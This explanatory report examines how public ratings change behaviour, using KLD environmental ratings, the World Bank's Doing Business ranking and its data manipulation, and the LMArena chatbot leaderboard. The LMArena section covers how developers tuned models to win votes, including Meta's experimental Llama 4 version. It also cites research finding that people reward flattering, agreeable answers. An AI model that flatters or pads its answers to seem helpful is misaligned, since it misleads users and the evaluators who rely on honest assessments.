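Sharkey and Bromley asked whether rating a company also affects its competitors. A firm might pollute less because rated competitors make it look bad, because it copies what the best of them do, or because it expects KLD to rate it next. They studied 252 firms from 2000 to 2004. They identified each firm's competitors with a method that compares the wording of product descriptions in companies' annual filings, then calculated the percentage of those competitors that KLD rated.

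On average, each one-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's competitors that KLD rated was associated with about 6.6% lower emissions. Rated firms accounted for this association, while unrated firms showed no reliable response overall. The pattern also varied by industry. The table shows which firms had lower emissions when KLD rated more of their competitors.

| Type of industry | Poorly rated firms | Other rated firms | Unrated firms |
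|---|---|---|---|
| More competitive | Yes | Yes | No |
| Less competitive | No | Yes | No |
| Heavily regulated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lightly regulated | No | Yes | No |

Poorly rated firms, which campaigners would most like to shame, responded to having rated competitors only where customers could easily go elsewhere or regulators were already watching. Chatterji and Toffel had similarly predicted a stronger response from firms that expected to gain more by improving. Unrated firms responded only in heavily regulated industries, where each additional percentage point in the share of competitors that were rated was associated with about 7% lower emissions. If this spillover is real, comparing rated firms with unrated ones understates the effect of ratings, because some unrated firms are also cutting emissions.

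The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The estimates imply that a poorly rated firm would cut its emissions by about 80% if the percentage of its competitors that were rated rose by ten points. That is hard to believe when firms typically respond by reducing leaks and improving wire-cutting. The percentage of rated competitors also jumped whenever KLD expanded, and the main models remove only a steady yearly trend, so the estimates may include the effects of other things that happened in those years. Sharkey and Bromley did check whether competitors' emissions were falling anyway, and the pattern among rated firms remained. They consider the differences between industries preliminary.

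The two studies also differ on firms that avoided a poor rating. In the working paper, firms with mixed or good ratings improved less than poorly rated firms. In Sharkey and Bromley's sample, they cut emissions substantially compared with unrated firms. But 84% to 94% of this group, depending on the year, had neither strengths nor concerns. Few had been praised, so neither study shows much about how companies behave after a rater praises them.

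### Generous companies that gave less

Another KLD rating, for charitable giving, provides better evidence on praise. In the early 1990s KLD began to label companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. Steven Lydenberg, who designed the ratings, hoped that companies without the label would give more. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos studied the label's effect in *Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue*, which they summarize in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* Companies with the label cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%, and those without it did not respond.

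Lewis and Carlos attribute this to managers' concerns about the label rather than to complacency. They argue that managers feared shareholders would take it as a sign that the company was giving away their money, and that managers did not want the extra scrutiny. Financial analysts and institutional investors did later penalize companies with favourable ratings. Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, since the gap in giving between the two groups had lasted for many years before the label existed.

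A simpler possibility is that companies learned where the threshold was and stopped giving more than they needed to. The new average of about 1.5% fits this well, but an average can't show whether companies dropped below the threshold to avoid the label or stopped just above it to get the label for less money. A rating with several levels would give companies that want the label less reason to cut back, but it might only make things worse for those avoiding it.

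The result may not carry over to pollution. Shareholders can easily see charity as a cost to them, but fewer leaks and fines may save them money. A rating is more likely to backfire when the people with power over a company dislike what the rating rewards.

### Whether the ratings measured anything

If KLD's ratings were inaccurate, companies that responded to them might have put their effort into the wrong things. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) tested KLD's environmental ratings against the records of 588 companies from 1991 to 2003.

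KLD's concern ratings summarized companies' past environmental performance fairly well, but with some large gaps. KLD had flagged 81% of the companies with the highest total emissions for substantial emissions, but only 53% of those with the highest emissions relative to their sales. A modest-sized company with heavily polluting plants therefore had a good chance of not being flagged.

Concerns also predicted later emissions and spills. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, each additional concern was associated with nearly three times the emissions and a 19% greater chance of a major spill. Most of the emissions gap arose because companies that pollute heavily tend to keep doing so. After adjustment for each company's earlier emissions, an additional concern was still associated with 33% higher emissions, so KLD's analysts had picked up something that the earlier figures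 alone did not show. This is compatible with the finding that poorly rated firms improved, because a company can cut its emissions substantially and still pollute more than its competitors.

Companies with more strengths in total did not go on to emit less, pay fewer penalties or have fewer spills. One strength, for environmental communications, was associated with lower penalties two years later, but with so many separate tests, a few such results could be luck. Companies with more strengths also tended to have slightly more concerns. Many academic studies nevertheless subtracted concerns from strengths to get a single score, which gives a company with five of each the same result as a company with none.

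The difference probably lies in what KLD counted. The concerns that Chatterji and colleagues examined most closely recorded harm that had already happened, such as emissions and fines. Several strengths recorded programmes and statements, which a company can add without changing much at its plants. Grades for AI companies rest heavily on published policies, so a developer could likewise improve its grade without changing much of what it does.

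### How far raters disagree

KLD was the most widely used rater when it expanded in 2001. A large industry has since grown up around rating companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, and the financial data firm MSCI bought KLD in 2010. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. The average for environmental scores alone was 0.53, so the disagreement isn't confined to vaguer subjects such as governance. KLD and MSCI agreed least with the other raters.

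Two raters can disagree for three reasons. They may cover different things, as when only one includes lobbying (scope). They may judge the same thing by different evidence, as when one uses staff turnover and the other uses labour lawsuits (measurement). Or they may give the same things different importance (weights). Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the formula that best reproduced each rater's final scores from its category scores. This let them calculate how much each kind of difference contributed to the disagreement.

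| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% |
| Scope | 38% |
| Weights | 6% |

Agreeing on weights would settle very little of the disagreement among ESG raters, although critics of composite indicators often argue about weights, as they did with *U.S. News*. Differences in measurement are harder to fix, partly because they are not just random error. A company that scored well with a rater in one category tended to score well with that rater in the others. This halo effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Analysts who like a company overall may be scoring it generously in every category, although the way agencies divide up the work could produce the same pattern.

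Disagreement among raters weakens the pressure on companies, because one rater may reward a change that another ignores. Berg and colleagues also worry that a chief executive paid according to one rating would "hit the target" but "miss the point". A single official standard would make the signal clearer, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose one, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. With several raters, a trick that improves one score may not improve the others, while real cuts in pollution should help with any rater that checks emissions.

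### What the case supports

The KLD studies suggest that a public rating can improve companies' real conduct, at least for a few years, if someone other than the rater measures the outcome and poorly rated companies have cheap ways to improve. There is much less evidence of this for companies that are already fairly clean, and for ratings that reward programmes instead of results.

KLD also depended on the law that required plants to report. Chatterji and Toffel note that the EPA's own figures were on two fairly obscure websites, where few investors would have looked. They suggest that governments use their legal powers to collect the data and that outside groups make sure people see it.

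## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

From 2003 to 2019 the World Bank published *Doing Business*, a yearly report that scored countries on how easy their laws made it to start and run a company. Unlike KLD, the World Bank was grading its member governments, which own it, borrow from it and buy advice from it. Many governments changed their laws to climb the ranking. The Bank ended the report in 2021, after investigators concluded that senior officials had pressed staff to alter the data.

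### How the score worked

The first edition covered five topics in 133 countries. The report grew to cover 190 countries and 12 topics, ten of which counted towards the overall score, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

The scores were based on a hypothetical firm rather than real companies. Justin Sandefur, an economist at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, explains that the Bank asked a small number of experts in each country, mostly lawyers, consultants and officials, what the law, strictly applied, would require of the firm. For starting a business, they reported the number of procedures, the number of days, the cost and the minimum capital.

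Because days and money come in different units, the Bank converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 100, a step called *normalization*. A fixed worst result scored 0 and the best performance, or "frontier", scored 100:

score = 100 × (worst − country's value) / (worst − best)

The Bank then averaged the ten topic scores, weighting them equally. India, for example, cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1. If the worst result is 100 days and the best is 0, India's score for time rises from 73 to 99. But time is only one of four components in one of ten topics, so the overall score rises by 26/40, or 0.65 points.

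As with the law schools, even a gain that small could move a country up several places. In the 2018 edition, a little under one extra point moved China up seven.

The Bank knew that ranks would get more attention than scores. In a 2005 paper, its staff argued that politicians and journalists easily understand a single rank, and that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." A full ranking followed in 2006. The Bank's website later advised governments to track their progress by score, but its press releases led with ranks. In 2013, an outside panel recommended that the Bank drop the overall ranking. The Bank declined, and supporters such as the economist Steve Hanke argued that the report would be useless as a policy tool without the ranking.

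### Evidence that governments responded

Governments set official targets for their rank. Russia planned to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia aimed for 40th. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports that more than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. The table compares these countries with the rest.

| | With a committee | Without |
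|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year, 2007–2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank, 2007–2014 | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

The last row suggests that committees picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. The two groups had similar incomes, growth and initial ranks, but a government keen on reform may be more likely to set up a committee. Doshi and colleagues also had no start dates for the committees, so they could not compare a country before and after it set one up.

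Researchers compared the years before and after 2006, when the full ranking began. Across 134 countries, the cost of starting a business was about 5% lower, and the number of procedures about 2% lower, than the earlier trend predicted. The evidence that either difference was more than chance was weak. The number of days and the minimum capital required showed no clear break from the trend. An effect would have been hard to detect, because the Bank had published the underlying data since 2002 and governments may already have been responding. The Bank also ranked nearly every country at once, which left no comparison group like the firms KLD never rated.

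Governments often said that a better rank would attract investors. To test this, Doshi and colleagues recruited 150 American investment professionals and told them the growth, inflation, unemployment and income per head of an unnamed emerging economy. Some also read that it ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, some read that it ranked 130th, and some got no rank. The professionals then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing.

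Investors who saw the rank of 30 answered 1.13 points higher, on average, than those who saw 130. Those who saw no rank answered 0.98 points higher than those who saw 130, although this gap shrank to 0.59 after adjustment for the investors' jobs, experience and similar factors. A rank of 30 was hardly better than no rank, so a bad rank seems to put investors off more than a good one attracts them, much as poor KLD ratings had more effect than good ones. Investors making real decisions know far more than five facts about a country, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller.

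### India's 30-place rise

Narendra Modi became India's prime minister in 2014 and set a target of 50th place in the ranking, later raised to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the industry department published 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators. State governments agreed to a 98-point plan, and the central government, working with the Bank, then ranked the states on it. Indian officials also lobbied the *Doing Business* team for a better score.

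In October 2017 India rose from 130th to 100th, and Modi gave a speech about it. Sandefur and his colleague Divyanshi Wadhwa recalculated the rise in *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (Center for Global Development, 2018). Whenever the Bank changed how it scored a topic, it published one year's scores under both methods. India's 2014 score for getting credit, for instance, was 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new one, so Sandefur and Wadhwa multiplied its later credit scores by 1.25. After they made these adjustments and held the set of countries constant, India rose only five places. The smaller rise may be partly because the constant set had fewer countries for India to overtake.

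Sandefur also found that the Bank had revised its 2017 data before it announced the rise, and that India would have started from 123rd on the revised figures. The Bank still used 130th in its announcement, which accounts for seven of the 30 places.

Shanta Devarajan, a senior Bank economist, replied in the World Bank's *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business* that India was one of only three countries to make eight reforms that year. He added that any country's rank depends on how the others perform. The only country the Bank had added in the previous four years was Somalia, which came last and so could not have changed India's rank. India clearly did reform, but the Bank's own headline had announced that India "jumps", even though Devarajan wrote that the Bank discouraged comparing ranks across changes of method.

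### Laws on paper and what firms experienced

A country could improve its score by changing a law, whether or not officials followed the new one. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the legal requirements in *Doing Business* with firms' experiences reported in the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys. The two were largely unrelated. Firms in some countries ranked poorly for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in better-ranked countries.

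Their explanation is that much business in poor countries runs on deals instead of rules. An earlier study of Africa, *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010), found that the gap between law and practice grew with the formal burden, because stricter rules create more room for deals. Firms may pay someone to get around the official requirements. Cutting a legal wait from 27 days to 1 would do little for a firm that was already paying to skip it, though it might help one without the money or connections to make a deal.

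*Chart of the Week #3*, by Sandefur and Wadhwa, found that an improvement in a country's *Doing Business* score did not reliably predict any change in what firms told the surveys. This is more damaging than a weak match between countries at one time, which does not prove that reforms had no effect. Sandefur and Wadhwa also object that the index counted the costs of regulation and none of its benefits, so a country with no government at all would do best on almost every measure. Unions and the International Labour Organization had made a similar complaint on behalf of workers, and the Bank eventually took its labour measures out of the ranking.

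### Chile and the changes of method

In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he could not defend the integrity of the process behind recent changes to the ranking's method, and he apologized to Chile. Chile's rank had moved between 25th and 57th, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability, a campaign group. It had fallen under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet, risen again under the conservative Sebastián Piñera, and fallen after Bachelet returned in 2014. Within days Romer withdrew any suggestion of political bias, and he left the Bank later that month.

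The figures supported his narrower complaint. In a blog post titled *Doing Business*, Romer recalculated Chile's rank using only the measures available in all five years from 2013 to 2017. Chile fell five places, compared with more than 20 in the published rankings. Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the rankings back to 2006 with a fixed method and a fixed set of countries, and most of Chile's swings disappeared.

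They doubted that anyone had set out to hurt Bachelet, and found much smaller discrepancies for most other countries. They worried that staff could see how a new method would affect each country's ranking before adopting it. They argued that if a change had put Chile first in the world, the Bank would surely have looked at it again.

The Bank then commissioned an audit. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, found a sound economic reason for each major change and no manipulation. They also found that new methods in the 2015 edition lowered Chile's score for getting credit by 18.8 points and for protecting minority investors by 6.7, and raised its score for resolving insolvency by 15.5. The net loss of 10 points lowered Chile's average over ten topics by 1 point, compared with 0.9 for the average country. Over three editions, the changes lowered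 Chile's score by about 2.7 points and the average country's by about 2.3, so Chile was affected only slightly more than average. But a country's rank depends on the scores of the countries just above and below it, and there is little way to tell from the average how the changes affected those countries.

Morck and Shou suggested that the Bank publish a second ranking based only on measures that had stayed the same, and put new concerns into new indicators. Devarajan defended the changes by arguing that the 2013 panel had asked for broader measures, and that freezing the index would have meant ignoring that advice.

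The audit covered Chile and 12 other economies in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 editions. Morck and Shou judged that the Bank's internal reviews made it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate one country's figures. By then, Bank staff had already manipulated a country's figures in the 2018 edition, which the audit did not cover.

### Pressure on the Bank's own staff

According to the World Bank, employees reported irregularities internally in June 2020. The bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), describes how staff had altered the figures for four countries.

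| Country | Edition | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | Better figures for starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes | 78th instead of 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Better figures for legal rights and time spent on a new tax | Overtook Jordan as top improver |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | Adjusted to match the Saudi tax change | None on its rank |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms left out | Dropped from the list of top improvers |

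In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their rank. A finished draft of the ranking showed China falling from 78th to 85th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, had staff calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which came to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. Staff next considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have helped other large countries.

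In the end, a small group looked for figures that were reasonably open to doubt and that they could change without affecting other countries' scores. One figure concerned a Chinese law that experts disagreed about, so the group gave China more credit for it. Judgement calls like this are easy to manipulate because each one looks defensible on its own.

Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it, and the investigators found no proof that he had ordered any improper change. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement from Georgieva, who by 2021 headed the International Monetary Fund, that she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. Simeon Djankov, a founder of *Doing Business* who was then advising her, denied any part in the revision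 and said he did not remember an email in which he approved the changes. The investigators did not find his denial credible, partly because the Bank's door records showed he was in Washington when he said he had mostly been in London.

Djankov attributed the Saudi change to two Bank officials responsible for the Middle East, who denied asking for it. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on *Doing Business* topics, and first place on the list would have made that advice look effective. Many employees considered this a conflict of interest. The investigators did not accuse Saudi Arabia, China or any other government of improper conduct.

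In Azerbaijan's case, the pressure was to lower the score. Djankov suspected that the government had influenced the experts who supplied the data. His team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had three left out anyway and later defended the decision. If the government had coached the experts, he was correcting a manipulated score. The Bank had no written rule for deciding such cases, so one manager could override the team's check on the basis of a suspicion.

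Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and public access to the underlying data. They also advised the Bank to consider keeping draft ranks within the *Doing Business* team. This would have made it harder for the president's office to object to China's rank before publication.

### Business Ready

The World Bank's replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), covered 50 economies in 2024 and 101 in its December 2025 edition, and the Bank planned a full edition for 2026. B-READY scores ten topics on three pillars: the rules, the public services that support them, and how efficiently the two work in practice. Experts still supply the data for the first two. According to the World Bank's *General Methodology*, the third uses surveys of real firms. This partly answers Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's objection.

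B-READY also looks beyond costs to firms. Its topics include labour and market competition, and the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* lists workers, consumers and the natural environment among the interests it aims to advance. B-READY publishes a separate score for each pillar, so readers can now see when a country has good laws but poor practice. Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that the average score for practice in the 2025 edition was 10% lower than the average for rules.

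The Bank now sorts economies into groups and no longer puts the main emphasis on a single overall rank, but governments and newspapers still quote ranks. A Philippine official welcomed 53rd place out of 101 in The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026). In September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Reforms to improve B READY ranking* (2026) reported that Pakistan was taking measures to improve on its 17th place.

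Some of the older criticisms also apply to B-READY. The Bank still sells advice to countries that it scores, although it has published a manual of safeguards. It is also refining the method and adding countries during the first three years, so comparisons between editions will be as unreliable as they were for Chile and India. The Philippine official has already explained that the 2025 edition included more advanced economies than the previous one.

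## The LMArena chatbot leaderboard

LMArena ranks chatbots by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer. It measures preference, not risk, but the arguments over it have produced the most detailed public record of AI developers competing for a place in a ranking. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It is now a company called Arena, and users had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that investors were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

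### From votes to a score

A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. LMArena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. The method gives each model a score, R, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

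P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Suppose model A wins 640 of its 1,000 matchups with model B and loses the rest. The odds in A's favour are 640 to 360, or 1.78 to 1, so the gap between their scores is 400 × log₁₀(1.78), which is 100 points. If B leads a third model, C, by another 100 points, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. LMArena's software calculates the scores for all the models at once by finding the set that best fits the votes.

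The gaps at the top are much smaller than 100 points. In the week of 16–22 November 2026, the leader had 1527 points and the tenth model had 1501, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家. With a gap of 26 points, voters would prefer the leader over the tenth model about 54% of the time. Ranks therefore magnify small differences, as they did for law schools.

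The scores also vary by chance. For evenly matched models, the standard deviation of the error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000. In September 2026, IT之家 listed the leader at 1507, plus or minus 5, and the runner-up at 1505, plus or minus 4, which was too close to tell which model people preferred.

### Many private versions, one published score

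The main critique of the leaderboard is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025). Many of them worked at Cohere, an AI developer with models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They began asking questions in late 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles. LMArena's organizers then told them that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

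Singh and colleagues collected records of 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena had removed private tests from the data it released, so the researchers also ran a program that collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They traced 27 private versions to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta's total was 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. These figures are approximate, because a model can be wrong about its maker and the researchers could not trace 14 other versions.

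A company could look at the private results, release the version it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished. This inflates the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because the company can choose the version whose score was raised most by luck. Luck is as likely to lower a single version's score as to raise it, but the highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the winning score will be about 20 points too high on average.

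| Equally good versions tested | Expected points of luck in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

In the November 2026 ranking, 19 points separated second place from tenth.

The table assumes that the versions are equally good and that their errors are independent. Real versions differ, so a company that picks the top scorer gets some real improvement as well as luck. Suppose the true levels of the 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise still has a standard deviation of 10. The best score will average 45 points above the typical version's true level, with about 36 of those points coming from voters' real preference for the chosen version and 9 from luck.

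The errors aren't fully independent either. All the versions face mostly the same opponents, so an error in the opponents' scores shifts all the versions' scores in the same direction and doesn't affect which one ranks highest. If half of the noise (measured as variance) is shared, the gain from luck in the 27-version case falls from 20 points to 14. A company may also adjust each new version after seeing the votes on the last one. The versions are then no longer random draws, and the gain could be much larger than the table suggests.

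Singh and colleagues tested the effect on the live leaderboard by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies differed by no more than the stated margins of error. This is true, but a company that publishes only its best result exploits noise within those margins. LMArena's better point is that it keeps collecting votes after a model is released, so luck affects the score less over time. If a winning score is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, another 3,600 votes will bring the excess down to about 5.

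The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. LMArena puts it at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The May 2025 version of the paper gives 17.7 points for 50 identical versions, using a formula that somewhat overstates the average maximum. An exact calculation with the same noise gives about 14 points, so the two sides' estimates of the effect of luck alone are fairly close.

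Most of the remaining disagreement is about the gain from testing versions that differ from one another. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 such versions raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box still gives the gain as about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena objects that the critics chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. The paper's appendix argues, in effect, that any real spread leaves a gain that more votes will not remove. That is correct, but outsiders can't tell how much Meta gained without seeing the scores of its 27 versions.

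LMArena also sees nothing wrong with this part of the gain, arguing that a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model. The leaderboard does this if the best model is the one voters like most. Singh and colleagues reply that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one when only the weaker family's developer can choose among many entries.

### Access to the votes

LMArena denies that it favoured large companies. It says that any developer could submit as many versions as its systems had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, did describe testing unreleased models anonymously and sharing the results privately. But LMArena also promises in its reply that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every developer may test several versions, so developers who had never asked might not have known that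 they could. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs.

Private tests also give companies data. Each battle sends a real user's question to two models, and a company that runs its own model can keep the question. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one version to three. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

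LMArena responded that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% it says the critics claimed. The figures differ mostly because the paper counts fully open-source models, at 8.9%, separately from other open models. Together, the two groups come to 38.6%. Under either count, two companies received about two-fifths of the data.

Some of the imbalance came from how often LMArena showed each model. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. These figures are rough because the daily samples contained only 100 to about 200 battles. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience.

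Singh and colleagues tested whether the data was useful by training three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures with different amounts of it. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard's users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of leaderboard data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
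|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed level or fell slightly. LMArena objects that another AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, rather than human voters. The paper defends the benchmark by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the human ranking. But that correlation was measured across models in general, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that it would hold as well for a model trained on this kind of data.

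The experiment also can't show whether the extra wins reflected real improvement. A model that has practised on real users' questions may simply have become better at answering them, and a multiple-choice test would not detect this. But the leaderboard's users are an unusual group. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Also, 7.3% of the questions asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so a developer with one month's questions has a fair idea of what voters will ask the next.

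The paper's last criticism is of how LMArena retires models. LMArena listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by March and April 2025, including nearly nine in ten open models and eight in ten closed ones. LMArena has to retire old models because it has a limited number of votes to share out, but a retired model keeps the score it earned on older questions. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that was good at Russian but retired early might now rank too low. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through a change in the type of question altered the order of the rest. The simulated models' skills were probably far more uneven than those of most real models, so the real leaderboard may be less distorted.

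### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's April 2025 launch announcement for Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison reproduces, mentioned "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed it was the model they could download. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model gave plainer answers, without the emojis that had filled the leaderboard version's answers.

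Meta had partly disclosed that the ranked version differed from the one available to the public. Tech Edition (2025) reported that Meta's website described the ranked version as "optimised for conversationality". When asked about it, Meta said that it experimented with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customized models, but that readers could not tell from the model's label that its result did not apply to the public version.

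In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena responded that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". It published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, changed its rules and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable model came 32nd, below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

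Luck in the voting is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places. Meta had evidently found a way to make a model that voters liked much more, but it then released a different one, which suggests that it did not think the version voters preferred was the better product. This is stronger evidence of gaming than the number of private tests, because a company can have good reasons to test 27 versions.

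### Length, formatting and flattery

In the published battles, the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Voters with only a minute may take a long, neatly formatted answer as a sign of care, and few will check whether all of it is true.

LMArena knew about this problem before Llama 4. In 2024 it introduced a correction called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in the use of headings, lists and bold type. The software estimates from the votes how much each feature helps an answer win, then removes that amount from the scores. Length mattered far more than the other features. Some small models that had ranked surprisingly high, including GPT-4o mini, fell after the correction.

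Suppose model A usually writes longer answers than model B and beats it in 60% of votes, which puts A 70 points ahead. If votes across the whole leaderboard show that this much extra length would turn an even match into a 57% win rate, length accounts for 49 of those points. The corrected gap is 21 points, so A would win about 53% of votes if both models wrote answers of the same length.

The correction treats padding and useful detail the same way. If longer answers tend to win because they are more complete, it removes credit that their developers deserved. It also adjusts only for the features it measures, so a developer can optimize for others instead.

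Flattery is harder to correct for than formatting, because a program can easily count headings but has to interpret an answer to detect flattery. The best-known evidence that people reward flattery comes from comparisons made outside LMArena. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, found that people choosing between two answers tended to favour the one that agreed with the user's stated views. LMArena's voters probably do the same, since they are judging answers to their own questions.

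For a risk dashboard, this matters most where people or AI models grade answers by impression. A model's tone could make it seem more honest or careful, just as Maverick's experimental version seemed more helpful.

### Arena as a business

LMArena has become much more valuable since the dispute. It raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, when investors valued it at $1.7 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the company raised $200 million more in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla.

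Arena's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service launched in September 2025 that sells detailed analysis of users' votes to businesses and AI labs. By June 2026, the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena earns money from companies that it ranks, much as the World Bank sold advice to countries that it scored. This doesn't show that anyone has altered a score, and Arena publishes its ranking software and some of its data so that outsiders can check its work. However, a lab that pays for the analysis can use it to learn what voters like.

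Arena's rules as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, directly address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score to appear at launch, before the model's full public release, must confirm in writing that the version tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena treats scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. The previous version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), allowed a developer to choose the standing instructions its public model received during testing, but the October version omits that line.

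Arena has adopted much less of what Singh and colleagues asked for.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Developers receive private results and can withdraw a version |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for accuracy and users' experience |
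| List all retired models publicly | Adopted |

A company can still test many versions and publish one score. The rules now remove most of the luck from that score, but the company learns what voters like from the tests.

Little direct public evidence shows how hard labs still tune their models for the leaderboard. Arena tells users that AI companies test many variations of a model to find the best one, and that testing them under codenames lets the public influence the choice. Its revenue growth shows that customers value the feedback, though they may use it to build better products as well as to climb the ranking.

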